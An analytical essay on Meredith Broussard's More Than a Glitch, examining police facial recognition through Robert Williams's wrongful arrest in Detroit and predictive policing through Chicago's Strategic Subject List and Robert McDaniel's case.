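# Meredith Broussard on facial recognition, predictive policing and race in More Than a Glitch

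## The argument of the book and the ideas behind it

Meredith Broussard's *More Than a Glitch* is a book about discrimination in computer systems. Broussard is a data journalist who teaches at New York University, and MIT Press published the book in March 2023. Two of its eleven chapters concern the police, with chapter 3 covering facial recognition and chapter 4 covering software that forecasts crime. The book also covers schools, disability, gender and medicine. Outside the police chapters, Broussard puts much of her hope in testing and repairing systems. The reviewer for American Scientist (2023) reads the police chapters as advice to move away from developing police technology altogether.

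Broussard was one of six women studying computer science at Harvard. She worked at Bell Labs and the MIT Media Lab, as she recalled in The Markup's interview *Confronting the Biases Embedded in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), then left the field for journalism. She later returned to writing code to report on other people's software. Her book *Artificial Unintelligence* came out in 2018, and she appears in *Coded Bias*, a 2020 documentary about Joy Buolamwini's research on facial recognition. Broussard writes in her doctoral thesis, *Investigating AI* (2025), that *More Than a Glitch* grew out of talks about *Artificial Unintelligence*, where audiences kept asking about its chapter on the people who founded artificial intelligence and how their beliefs shaped the field.

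"Facial recognition" covers different tasks. A phone unlocks by comparing one face with one stored face. The police use relevant to chapter 3 is face search, in which an officer submits a single photograph, often a still from a security camera, and the software compares it with a database of faces and returns the most similar ones, ranked by score. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence and Unconscious Bias Risk*, a review of the book, highlights Broussard's point that such a system computes similarity and never a definite match. Unless the operator sets a minimum score, the list has a top entry even when the person sought is not in the database. A result that shows someone other than the person sought is a false match.

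Predictive policing uses statistics to forecast crime, and it comes in two kinds. Place-based systems use the times and locations of past incidents to identify areas where more are likely, so that a department can send patrols there. Person-based systems score individuals on how likely they are to be involved in a future crime, but the kind of involvement can be unclear. American Scientist describes the case of Robert McDaniel in Chicago, whom software linked to a future shooting without indicating whether he would shoot someone or be shot.

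### From records to predictions

Broussard set out her general argument most plainly in *Confronting Race, Gender and Ability Bias in Tech*, a talk she gave at Cambridge in May 2023. A developer gathers as much data as possible and has a computer build a model, which is a mathematical description of the patterns in the data. The developer then uses the model to make predictions or decisions about new cases. But the data come from an unequal world, so a model that fits them well will carry the inequality forward, whether or not anyone meant it to. In the same talk, she urged her listeners to attend to present harms to real people rather than imagined future ones.

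As an example from mortgage lending, Broussard cites an investigation by The Markup, a news organisation that examines algorithms. The investigation found that lenders' approval software was 40 to 80 per cent more likely to deny applicants of colour than white applicants, and that the gap was above 250 per cent in some metropolitan areas. Broussard infers that the models learned this pattern from records of past lending, because American lenders long discriminated by race. The figures don't establish that cause, since a fixed, hand-written rule, such as one that penalises applicants for a limited credit history, could produce similar numbers without learning from old loans.

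Broussard's examples do not all work the same way. The formula that American doctors used to estimate kidney function contained a multiplier for Black patients, who therefore qualified for the transplant waiting list later than everyone else. In her interview with The Markup, she traced the multiplier to a false assumption that Black people have greater muscle mass. That fault differs from the fault in a model that copies old lending decisions. Another example is the soap dispenser in *Splitting the Cookie*, an essay that Broussard adapted from the book. In a 2017 video, the dispenser gives soap to a light-skinned man and to a white paper towel, but not to Chukwuemeka Afigbo, whose skin is dark. Broussard guesses that light-skinned engineers tried it on their own hands, saw that it worked and stopped testing.

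Predictive policing resembles the mortgage example because the records themselves are the problem. Face search is closer to the soap dispenser, since the trouble starts with whose faces the developers collected. Broussard accepts that a wider range of training photographs would make the software more accurate, but her case against it doesn't rest on error alone. In *The Technologies Are Not As Robust As Anybody Imagines*, an interview with getAbstract, she argues that police would still use a more accurate tool mostly against poorer communities and communities of colour. That seems right about surveillance, which better software would not reduce. Her argument is less convincing about false matches, because having fewer of them would still spare some innocent people an arrest.

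Broussard's opposition to the technology depends on what the police and society are like now. She said in MIT Technology Review's *Meet the AI expert who says we should stop using AI* (2023) that it would be "a different story" if everybody were a first-rate computer scientist with training in sociology, and if the country had fully funded schools and social equity. In practice this amounts to opposing the technology, but someone who thinks better of the police or society than she does could accept most of her premises and still disagree with her.

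Broussard argues that people fail to notice these problems because of technochauvinism, her word for the assumption that computational solutions are better than all others. In *Splitting the Cookie*, she argues that this assumption rests on a claim that the people who build and program computers are better than other people. Anyone who takes a program's output as neutral has little reason to check whom the program fails. In her account, some technochauvinists have something to sell, and others want status or are simply enthusiastic.

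The thesis reprints a passage of the book that applies the idea to the police. From the 1990s, many large American police departments adopted CompStat, a system for collecting crime statistics and judging performance by them. Broussard argues that the weekly meetings about the numbers taught officers and officials to believe the numbers were objective, and so prepared the way for AI. Her summary of the two policing chapters in the thesis adds no new police cases, but it shows that she built chapter 3 by pairing one man's arrest with Buolamwini's research.

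Broussard sometimes makes sweeping claims about what computers can't do. *Splitting the Cookie* lists predicting crime, recognizing faces effectively and grading essays among the things that algorithms can't do, but cites no test results for any of them. A list like that, written in 2023, dates quickly. Her argument is stronger without it, because even a tool that works well can be used mostly on people whom the police already watch too closely.

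### Why not a glitch

Broussard uses "glitch" to mean a temporary blip, unexpected but minor, that a quick change to the code will fix. In another passage that the thesis reprints, she distinguishes glitches, which developers can dismiss, from bugs, which make software fail and deserve a developer's attention. Developers use mental shortcuts to decide which problems merit fixing. Broussard objects that many people treat racial bias in a program as a glitch.

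Broussard's argument goes beyond replacing the word "glitch" with "bug." She holds that the biases are structural, built in from the beginning, and that no quick update will remove them. The kidney formula complicates this claim because it did change. Broussard told getAbstract that the new version leaves race out and that the change came while her book was in copy-editing. Rewriting the formula removed a racist rule, but it took pressure from activists, patients and doctors, which fixing a glitch would not normally require. Her claim that the biases are structural makes most sense as an explanation of why these faults arise and last, but it is too strong if it means that nobody can fix a particular one.

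Much of this comes from Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist at Princeton University. Her *Race After Technology* (2019) "had a big impact on me", Broussard told The Markup in 2022, before her own book came out. Benjamin writes about what she calls the New Jim Code, technologies that reproduce racial inequality while their promoters present them as fairer than the open discrimination of the past. She distinguishes four forms: engineered inequity, default discrimination, coded exposure and technological benevolence. Some designs amplify racial hierarchies outright, many replicate social divisions by ignoring them, and others try to cure bias but make it worse. Benjamin's fifth chapter, "Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice", places the four forms on a spectrum from the most obvious to the oblivious.

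"Default Discrimination", the second chapter of Benjamin's 2019 book, begins with a driver in Brooklyn whom Google Maps told to turn right on "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". Getting a computer to read an X as a Roman numeral had been difficult, so from a strictly technical point of view the program had done well, but it didn't recognize the X as part of Malcolm X's name. Benjamin treats such an error as evidence of how the whole system runs and of whose concerns its designers had in mind. "This is more than a glitch," she writes, four years before Broussard published *More Than a Glitch*.

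On this view, automated systems discriminate unless someone prevents it, even without a hostile programmer, because their makers build them on an unequal society. Benjamin gives the example of a questionnaire used in parole decisions, which covers criminal history, education, jobs, money and neighbourhood but never mentions race. She argues that because racism has affected all of these, the answers measure how far it has shaped a person's life.

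Broussard applies the same reasoning to police patrols. The software draws on data from places that police already watch, so it will "always" be more likely to send them to Black neighbourhoods like the one where she grew up. She proposes calling the programs "crime production algorithms". Her evidence does not support the word "always". The reasoning fits offences that officers find by looking, such as drug possession, much better than it fits murder or car theft, which police usually record because somebody reports them.

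Broussard turns Benjamin's idea into a working rule, which is to expect discrimination and look for it. In *How to Investigate an Algorithm* (2023), which comes from the book's chapter on auditing algorithms, she calls this her "animating principle". Before testing a system, she wants a written list of the kinds of people it might fail, defined by combinations of race, gender and disability. She also assumes that AI works less well than people imagine.

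This is a sensible way to decide where to look for problems, but it would be a bad basis for concluding that one has found them. Broussard mostly keeps these two uses separate. At Cambridge she told the audience that an organisation's algorithm is racist, then corrected herself to "most likely racist". She was less careful in Undark's *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias* (2023), where she said that people who start looking for problems in algorithmic systems are going to find them.

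The case of Sujin Kim shows both the rule's usefulness and its limit. Kim was a student at the University of Michigan in 2021 when a testing company held back her scores for a graduate-school exam because of a problem with her identity photographs. Broussard suspected racism in the software that compared the pictures. Kim thought that her face might have been out of frame. Broussard reports that both explanations were plausible and doesn't choose between them. The rule had led her to a good hypothesis, but determining which explanation was right would have required the photographs and some access to the software.

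### Two children and a cookie

If the search finds a difference between groups, somebody still has to judge whether it is unfair, and Broussard thinks a computer can help with only part of that judgment. In *Splitting the Cookie*, she gives the example of the last cookie in her mother's jar, which she and her younger brother both wanted. The calculation is easy, since each child gets 50 per cent, but a real cookie breaks into a big half and a little half, and the argument starts again. So she would offer to let her brother choose what they watched on television after dinner if she could have the big half, and both were content.

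The even split illustrates mathematical fairness, a result calculated to be equal, while the deal illustrates social fairness, a result that the people concerned accept as fair. Broussard argues that computers can calculate only mathematical fairness, and that people get into trouble when they use them to settle disputes about social fairness. The family story is limited evidence for her argument. Broussard was much older than her brother, a difference in power she points out, and a small child can accept a bad bargain. But the story does show that the solution depended on something outside the calculation, since measuring the two halves would not have brought up the television.

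Broussard counts about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and calls them mutually exclusive. That is too strong, since some are only weaker versions of others and can be met together. But others do conflict in important cases. Benjamin quotes an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into scores that rated how likely people arrested in Broward County, Florida, were to reoffend. The scores were wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, which is fair by one measure. Yet they falsely marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Someone has to choose which measure counts, and can't do so by arithmetic.

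The cookie story fits policing poorly because both children are there when the cookie is divided. People affected by a face search or crime forecast are rarely present when a police department buys the software, and they have little to bargain with. A department could equalise its error rates between groups and still not know whether the people on its patrol routes consider the result fair.

None of this shows that officers are fairer without computers. LLRX quotes a line from chapter 4 in which Broussard asks for both human checks on computational decisions and computational checks on human ones. So she leaves some room for software in the justice system, at least where it checks the people in power.

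### Tools that change their users

Charles Barbour, a scholar at Western Sydney University, admired the book's politics in *Can a machine be racist?*, his March 2023 review for The Conversation, but questioned its view of technology, which he found "rather humanist and instrumental". Broussard treats AI as a tool that reflects whoever uses it, so any bias in it comes from society and will lessen as society improves. Barbour draws on a tradition that includes Donna Haraway, Friedrich Kittler and Bruno Latour, who have long argued that technologies also make and use people. He writes that asking how humans can control AI is different from asking how AI will change what humans are, and he wants the two lines of inquiry to meet.

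Much of this is remote from police work, but in Broussard's cases, too, forecasts and statistics changed how people behaved. McDaniel's neighbours noticed the official visits that followed the forecast and took him for an informer, and he was shot twice. Barbour remarks that the prediction could be said to have caused what it predicted. He also quotes Broussard's sentence "Computers just reflect the existing reality," which does not fit what happened to McDaniel. In the CompStat passage, similarly, the statistics changed what police officers valued, and those officers then wanted more statistics.

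So Broussard's examples already show the effect that Barbour finds missing from her theory. Taking it seriously would not weaken her case for keeping these systems away from the police, and would probably strengthen it. But it does weaken her more general advice to pick the right tool for the task. A police department that chooses carefully when it buys a tool may judge it quite differently after using it for some years, because by then the tool will have changed what the department counts as its task.

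## The arrest of Robert Williams and police facial recognition

Broussard's main case in chapter 3 is the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from a suburb of Detroit whom police mistook for a shoplifter after a facial recognition search. The American Civil Liberties Union represented him, and its *Williams v. City of Detroit* describes his arrest as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow a false match. His lawsuit produced sworn testimony and an expert report, so outsiders can follow the police work almost step by step.

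On 2 October 2018, someone in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Williams's lawyers write in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the thief spent two minutes in the shop and spoke face to face with a salesperson for about 25 seconds. Detroit police had the case within days but, the lawyers allege, did not work on it for five months. In March 2019 a detective asked for a facial recognition search, and the department's analysts passed the request to the Michigan State Police.

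Michael King, who studies biometrics at the Florida Institute of Technology, reconstructed that search for Williams's lawyers in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023). He estimates that the face in the still was about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that some systems can work with 35 pixels between the eyes if the picture is otherwise good, but this face was in shadow, at an angle and partly under the cap.

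The state's system, from DataWorks Plus, compared the still with about 49 million photographs, including some from expired driving licences. It ran two matching programs, one from Rank One Computing and one from NEC, and each returned 243 candidates. An old licence photograph of Williams came ninth on Rank One's list. He wasn't on NEC's list, and his newer licence photograph, which was also in the database, was on neither. The analyst also tried the FBI's system, which returned no candidates.

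She picked Williams by eye. She rated the still "poor", and eight of the 13 features on her form were wholly or partly hidden. A supervisor, who received only the still and the licence photograph, approved her choice within four minutes. The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest.

Donald Bussa, the detective who took over the case, put Williams's newer licence photograph in a set of six. He couldn't get any of the shop's staff to look at the set, so he showed it to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had never seen the thief in person. She chose Williams. Williams's lawyers allege that another detective had already told her about the face match, and that she compared the photographs with a still from the video while Bussa stood nearby. In his request for a warrant, Bussa wrote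 that facial recognition "came back with a hit". He didn't mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness.

Police arrested Williams in his driveway on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. The next day, officers questioning him about other thefts showed him the still, and he held it up beside his face. Two of his lawyers, Burton-Harris and Mayor, wrote that one officer then said the computer must have got it wrong. The police kept him for about eight more hours anyway. They released him on bond after roughly 30 hours in all, and prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later.

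American Scientist, retelling the chapter, says police held Williams for 18 hours without explaining the details of the arrest. This does not necessarily contradict the court papers. The whole detention lasted 30 hours, and Williams himself wrote that after police took his mugshot and DNA, 18 hours passed without anyone explaining the accusation.

### Software error and police error

The software made an error of a sort when it ranked an innocent man above millions of other people, but the state police had set it up in a way that made such errors routine. King concludes that the system had no effective minimum score, so each program filled its list of 243 photographs even when the resemblance was weak. If every photograph on a list shows a different person, at least 242 are wrong, and all 243 are wrong if the thief has no photograph in the database. King argues that a quality filter should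 reject low-quality stills before a search begins.

The vendor's own checks would not have caught this. DataWorks's general manager told reporters, in an article that the AI Incident Database reprints, that the company did not formally measure accuracy or bias. It ran informal searches using low-quality pictures of people it knew were in the system. Because those people were all in the database, the searches could not test what happens when the person is missing and every candidate is therefore wrong.

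The remaining errors were human. Nobody asked why a newer photograph of the same man had failed to match. Bussa didn't check where Williams had been during the theft. Williams's lawyers write that he was driving home from work outside Detroit. James Craig, the police chief at the time, called it "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Craig also guessed that the software, used alone, would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time. He wasn't citing a measured error rate, but the guess is not unreasonable given lists of 243 candidates.

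However, the two kinds of error are hard to separate. A face search picks people because they look like the still, so asking someone to compare them with the same still adds almost nothing, even though it seems to be a second piece of evidence. The same problem would weaken a line-up with a real eyewitness, because the software has searched through millions of people to find a good lookalike. Face search can therefore spoil one of the ordinary checks on a mistaken lead, which is a better argument against the tool than the fact that it was wrong.

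American Scientist treats the case as an example of unchecked technochauvinism. The term fits Bussa's use of the word "hit" better than it fits the state police, whose own form carried a warning against reading the result that way.

### The settlement with Detroit

Detroit settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000. The new police rules are part of the agreement attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

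Detroit officers may now run a face search only on a still image, and only for robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or first-degree home invasion. A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with any lead. The paperwork must list anything that makes the picture unreliable and give the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. In Williams's case, that would have drawn attention to the newer licence photograph that didn't match.

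Officers can no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition lead and a line-up without other reliable evidence. They also need independent evidence before they hold a photo line-up. The witness must have seen the offender in person, and the officer who shows the photographs must not know which one shows the suspect. The department also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

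These rules would have stopped the Williams arrest at several points. But his lawyers allege that Detroit had already barred face searches for non-violent thefts in September 2019, more than three months before officers arrested him. Nobody applied the new policy to old leads. The department, however, told Michigan Public, for *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), that only general policies had applied at the time of the arrest.

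Limiting searches to violent crime doesn't solve the problem either. ABC News, in *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, describes a woman who said police wrongly charged her with carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The chief tightened the rules again after her case. According to the ACLU of Michigan, Detroit police are known to have wrongfully arrested three people after face searches, all of them Black.

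### What *Gender Shades* measured

Broussard relies on *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, to explain why such software fails some people more than others. They collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by sex and skin type. They ran the portraits through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7 per cent of the darker-skinned women. Error rates for darker-skinned men, the group that includes Williams, ranged from 0.7 to 12 per cent.

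That test had programs guess people's sex, not identify them, so its figures don't measure how often a face search returns the wrong person. Broussard blurred this distinction in her 2023 Cambridge talk, hosted by the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, when she said the paper had found facial recognition best at recognizing light-skinned men and worst at recognizing dark-skinned women. The book may be more careful, since Sim (2024), in *Meredith Broussard, More Than a Glitch*, lists identifying people and guessing their sex as separate topics of chapter 3.

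She also said that the team had looked at the training data behind most of the major systems and found mostly light-skinned men. In fact, Buolamwini and Gebru measured the make-up of benchmarks, public sets of photographs that researchers use for testing. About 80 per cent of the people in one benchmark and 86 per cent in another had lighter skin. They did not have access to the vendors' own training data, so the benchmarks are only indirect evidence of what the companies trained on. Skewed benchmarks still matter, because a developer who tests on them can miss a failure for the same reason the soap dispenser's makers may have missed theirs.

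### Errors in matching faces

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests facial recognition programs, provides better evidence on matching. King quotes its December 2019 report on demographic effects, which found that false positive rates often varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. A false positive occurs when a program accepts photographs of two different people as the same person. The rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans.

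The largest ratios came from comparing one face with one other face. In searches of a whole database, the gap depended heavily on the program, and NIST noted that the most equitable programs were also among the most accurate. King and Kevin Bowyer, a computer scientist at the University of Notre Dame, also found more false positives for African Americans in their own research, but could not show that skin tone was the sole cause.

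Even a tiny error rate can produce several false matches when the database is large. If a program compares one photograph with 10 million faces, none of which belongs to the person sought, and wrongly accepts one in a million, it will return about 10 wrong candidates. If the rate is ten times higher for one group, and that rate applies to every comparison, the program will return about 100. The increase would be smaller in a mixed database, because the higher rate mostly applies to comparisons between members of the same group.

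This example doesn't fit Michigan's settings. Each program returned 243 candidates whatever their scores, so a higher false match rate could not have lengthened the lists. It could have raised the wrong candidates' scores, but the analyst testified that she didn't use the scores. A photo of a white thief in the same cap and shadow would also have produced 243 candidates from each program. The racial gap in matching is real, and Williams's lawyers blame it, but the evidence that it caused this false match is weak. King considers the poor quality of the still image far more important.

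Defenders of the technology can cite a much better figure, but it measures the opposite error from the one in Detroit. King (2023), in *Face Quality As a Gate for Launching Forensic Searches*, quotes NIST's statement that the best programs, given good portraits and a database of 12 million people, miss the right person only about 0.1 per cent of the time. A program that almost never misses the right person can still return wrong people when the right one isn't in the database. The figure also isn't broken down by race, and the still from the Shinola shop was far from a good portrait.

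### Would accuracy be enough?

Broussard expects police to use even a more accurate tool mostly on poorer communities and communities of colour, so her main argument doesn't depend on any of these figures. At Cambridge she concluded that police should not use facial recognition at all.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that no realistic set of rules would make the benefits worth the harm. Burton-Harris and Mayor give the example of a perfectly accurate program that could identify a man at a protest the government dislikes. Greater accuracy makes the harm worse in that case. But the example doesn't settle whether police should use facial recognition to investigate a murder when they have a clear photograph of the killer.

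Studies of arrests have reached different results. King quotes a 2022 paper by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, which found that police use of the technology was associated with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people. Some of that difference may come from the kind of department that chooses to adopt the technology. A 2024 paper by Johnson and several colleagues, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, linked adoption to less violent crime and did not find a wider racial gap in arrests for violence. Together, the papers make it hard to say that face search always increases racial disparity, or that it has no effect on crime.

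Despite his criticism, King calls face search a very powerful tool, since no human could look through 49 million photographs for a lead. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) goes further and argues that people who blame the technology for wrongful arrests misunderstand that police are meant to use it as one aid in an ordinary investigation. Mayor wanted lawmakers to stop police use altogether in 2020, but after the settlement she told ABC News that officers could take a lead and then do "old-fashioned police work".

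A policy of treating face matches only as leads may not prevent wrongful arrests. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. His lawyers say the department already had such a policy. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, and he refused the detective immunity at this stage.

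Other recent lawsuits make similar claims. In July 2025, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested a 50-year-old woman named Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that her complaint accuses Fargo police of treating a face match as probable cause without other evidence. *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) reports that the liability of Reno, Nevada, may depend on how the city trained its officers.

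Rules on corroboration would prevent most of these arrests if officers followed them, but the record gives little reason to assume they will. Detroit's rules are stronger than most because a court can enforce them. If they work, they will be a serious counterexample to Broussard's view that police should stop using facial recognition.

In May 2023, King counted five documented wrongful arrests, all of Black men. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the count at over a dozen by June 2026. This is a minimum, because people seldom learn that a face search led the police to them; Williams found out from an officer's remark. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police run and how many lead to arrests. The number of searches is certainly large, since Burton-Harris and Mayor were already citing reports in 2020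 that the FBI had used the technology hundreds of thousands of times.

MIT Technology Review raised another objection with Broussard, that bans discourage people from making the technology fairer or more accurate. She replied that she does not support police use and that the history of police technology had not encouraged her. This doesn't quite answer the objection. A better answer is that police are not the only customers, since phone makers and airports also want accurate face matching. King describes dramatic improvement during a period when, according to Williams's lawyers, at least 20 American jurisdictions banned police use.

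### Live video

Williams's case began with a facial recognition search after the event, whereas live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a list of people the police want to find. In Marketplace's *Bias generated by technology is "more than a glitch," expert says* (2023), Broussard contrasted live police use with unlocking a phone, which doesn't much worry her. She argued that live police use could subject people with darker skin to more surveillance and false arrests, because the software misidentifies them more often. "Let's maybe not do that," she said, which is milder than her rejection of all police use at Cambridge a month later.

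The number of comparisons supports Broussard's contrast between unlocking a phone and scanning a crowd. A phone makes a single comparison. A camera that checks 100,000 passers-by against a list of 1,000 people makes 100 million comparisons, which would produce about 100 false alarms at an error rate of one in a million. A more accurate program would produce fewer false alarms, but it would still check every passer-by. Detroit's settlement bars its police from using facial recognition on live or recorded video, although they may search with a still taken from a recording.

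Broussard praised the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, then still a draft, for separating low-risk uses from high-risk ones. Since February 2025, the final law has banned police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public places. Member states may allow exceptions to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Except in urgent cases, police need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. The ban doesn't cover later searches with stored images, like the one that led Detroit police to Williams. The law classes those searches as high-risk.

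## Robert McDaniel, Pasco County and lists of future offenders

Robert Williams was arrested after a real theft, but Chapter 4 of Broussard's book turns to people whom police pursued before any crime had taken place. One of its main cases is Robert McDaniel. In July 2013 a Chicago police commander, Barbara West, visited his home unannounced in Austin, a largely Black neighbourhood on the city's West Side. McDaniel, then 22, learned that he was on a list of more than 400 people whom the department considered most likely to commit violence or be victims of it.

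The following month, Gorner reported in *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence* that the visit was cordial. West told McDaniel that she knew his best friend had been killed the year before, and that the same could happen to him. She warned him that any further crime, however petty, would bring the full force of the law. A colleague from a criminal justice college offered help with job training and other services. McDaniel had several arrests for minor offences, including one for domestic battery, and a single misdemeanour conviction.

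The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) recounts what happened next, mostly in McDaniel's own words. Officers hung around the shop where he worked and questioned his managers. His neighbours had seen the police come to his door and leave without arresting him, and some decided he was an informant. He talked to reporters and to the makers of a German documentary, *Pre-Crime* (2017), hoping to clear his name, but the cameras made people more suspicious. Some time after the filming, a man in a passing car shot him in the knee. McDaniel can't remember the date, and The Verge could not confirm the shooting from police records. On 13 August 2020 two gunmen shot him again, in an alley near his home.

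### What the list predicted

The first version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List estimated only a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim, according to *Predictions put into practice*, the RAND Corporation's evaluation of the pilot (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). Police, however, presented the list as a forecast of both shooters and victims.

It did so from two numbers. The first was the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. The second was the number of victims one step further away, who had been arrested with someone who had been arrested with the subject. The model covered five years of these links and gave recent ones more weight, and each additional link raised the estimated risk by more than the last. For a few people it produced risks thousands of times higher than the general public's. The developers didn't trust figures that extreme,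 so they capped the score at "500+".

McDaniel had once been arrested on a marijuana charge with the friend who was killed. That would have given him one direct link, and people on the list averaged only 1.16. It isn't certain that the software alone put him there. Each police district was supposed to receive its 20 highest scorers plus everyone who scored 500 or more, but a central police office changed the selection using its own intelligence, so the 426 people on the final list were not simply those with the highest scores.

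Later versions forecast whether someone would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) gives the inputs for version 5:

- times the person had been a shooting victim
- times the person had been a victim of aggravated battery or assault
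- age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- arrests for violence
- arrests for unauthorised use of a weapon
- drug arrests
- gang affiliation
- whether the person's involvement in crime was rising or falling

Version 6 dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation as inputs. Race was never an input, and the Chicago Police Department's *Strategic Subject List*, a public data release, states that the score left out both race and sex. But the inputs didn't explain every score. View from the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook* reports the newspaper South Side Weekly's finding that a second step adjusted scores based on a person's associates. A young man with no arrests for violence or guns could therefore reach 500.

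The 2013 list was compiled without using race, but about 77 per cent of the people on it were Black, in a city where about a third of residents were. Of the 17,754 people with at least one arrest link to a homicide victim, 77.5 per cent were Black, so picking the riskiest people from that group added almost no disparity. The disparity already existed in who had an arrest record and whose associates had been killed. This supports Ruha Benjamin's point that a system can reproduce inequality without using race, but it doesn't show how much of the gap came from biased arrests and how much from the unequal risk of being killed.

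### What the evaluations found

Chicago refused to assign people to the list at random, so Saunders and her colleagues had to build a comparison group. They could do this because many people with similar scores had been left off. They used each unlisted person's record to estimate the probability *p* that the person would be listed, then weighted that person by *p*/(1 − *p*). An 80 per cent chance of being listed gave a weight of 4, and a 20 per cent chance gave a weight of 0.25. The weighted group closely resembled the listed people, and the researchers adjusted for the remaining differences.

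Over the next year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or a homicide. The city's homicides fell by about 3.9 a month after the list was introduced, but the decline had already begun by then, and the researchers found a similar fall when they treated October 2012 as the list's start date.

People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as a matched group to be arrested for a shooting. Only nine people on the list and five in the matched group were arrested, so a handful of cases could have changed that figure. Saunders and colleagues report the police's explanation that detectives looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list may have helped solve some crimes, but it was no longer being used to protect the people on it.

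The forecast was better than chance but wrong about most people. Three of the 426 people listed (0.7 per cent) died by homicide within a year, 233 times the rate for Chicagoans without a criminal record. Yet those three were fewer than 1 per cent of the city's 405 homicide victims. About 93 per cent of the people listed were not recorded as victims of a shooting or arrested for one that year. The developers later reported that 29 per cent of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved model were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a high rate for such a rare event, and it counts against Broussard's flat statement that algorithms can't predict crime. But nobody outside the project evaluated versions 2 to 5.

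Police preferred a different figure. Miller (2016), in *More on CPD's "strategic subject list"*, reports Superintendent Eddie Johnson's claim that about 78 per cent of one weekend's homicide victims were on the list. That share is easy to raise by listing more people, and it doesn't show how many listed people became victims, which is what matters to someone the police visit because they are on the list.

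By July 2018 the department had scored 399,412 people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that a single arrest in the previous four years was enough to give someone a score, even if it was for a non-violent misdemeanour, while a gunshot victim who had never been arrested got no score. Arrests counted even when the charges were dropped. The department left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019, and officers could see them whether or not their work required it. Scores also appeared in arrest reports and reached prosecutors. One district commander guessed that 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's own data listed 16.3 per cent as confirmed members. The department shut down the programme, which had received $3.8 million in federal grants, on 1 November 2019.

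### The offer of help

The best defence of the list is that it was meant to keep people alive. It drew on research by the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, who found that homicide victims in two West Side neighbourhoods had often been arrested with other people who had been shot. He compared the danger to sharing needles, because a person can be exposed through friends without doing anything violent. On that view, finding the people at risk and offering them work or counselling is close to public health. Christopher Mallette, who made the offers alongside West, told Gorner that two or three people had thanked them.

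In practice few people received anything like this. Only one of the city's 22 districts made formal visits, and those visits reached less than 5 per cent of the people on the list. The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had used the services. Elsewhere commanders had little guidance, and most told officers to make more contact with the people listed. The study shows that a department can produce a list of vulnerable people and then mostly give them more policing. It gives no reason to think that help fails, because so few people received it.

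The first model had identified McDaniel as a possible victim, but the police who visited him told him to behave or face the consequences. According to Gorner, he was considering the offer of services in 2013. When The Verge brought him together with one of his original visitors years later, he turned down help finding work because he associated it with the system that had put him in danger.

### Did the forecast cause the shootings?

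In *More Than a Glitch ft. Meredith Broussard*, Balakrishnan takes the chapter to mean that the software's predictions, and the department's trust in them, led to the shooting of an innocent man. Gorner's article is the strongest evidence for this because it came out before either shooting. McDaniel was already worried in August 2013 that neighbours would take him for an informant. He also told The Verge that, after the first shooting, someone connected to the gunman said people didn't believe McDaniel's story.

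The list had marked McDaniel as someone at high risk of being shot, so the attacks on him could mean either that the forecast was accurate or that it led to them. Austin had 72 of Chicago's 775 homicides in 2020, and he could have been shot there for reasons unrelated to the list. The evidence that the list led to the attacks is McDaniel's account of the gunmen's motive, which is hard to check because he refused to go to the police about the second attack.

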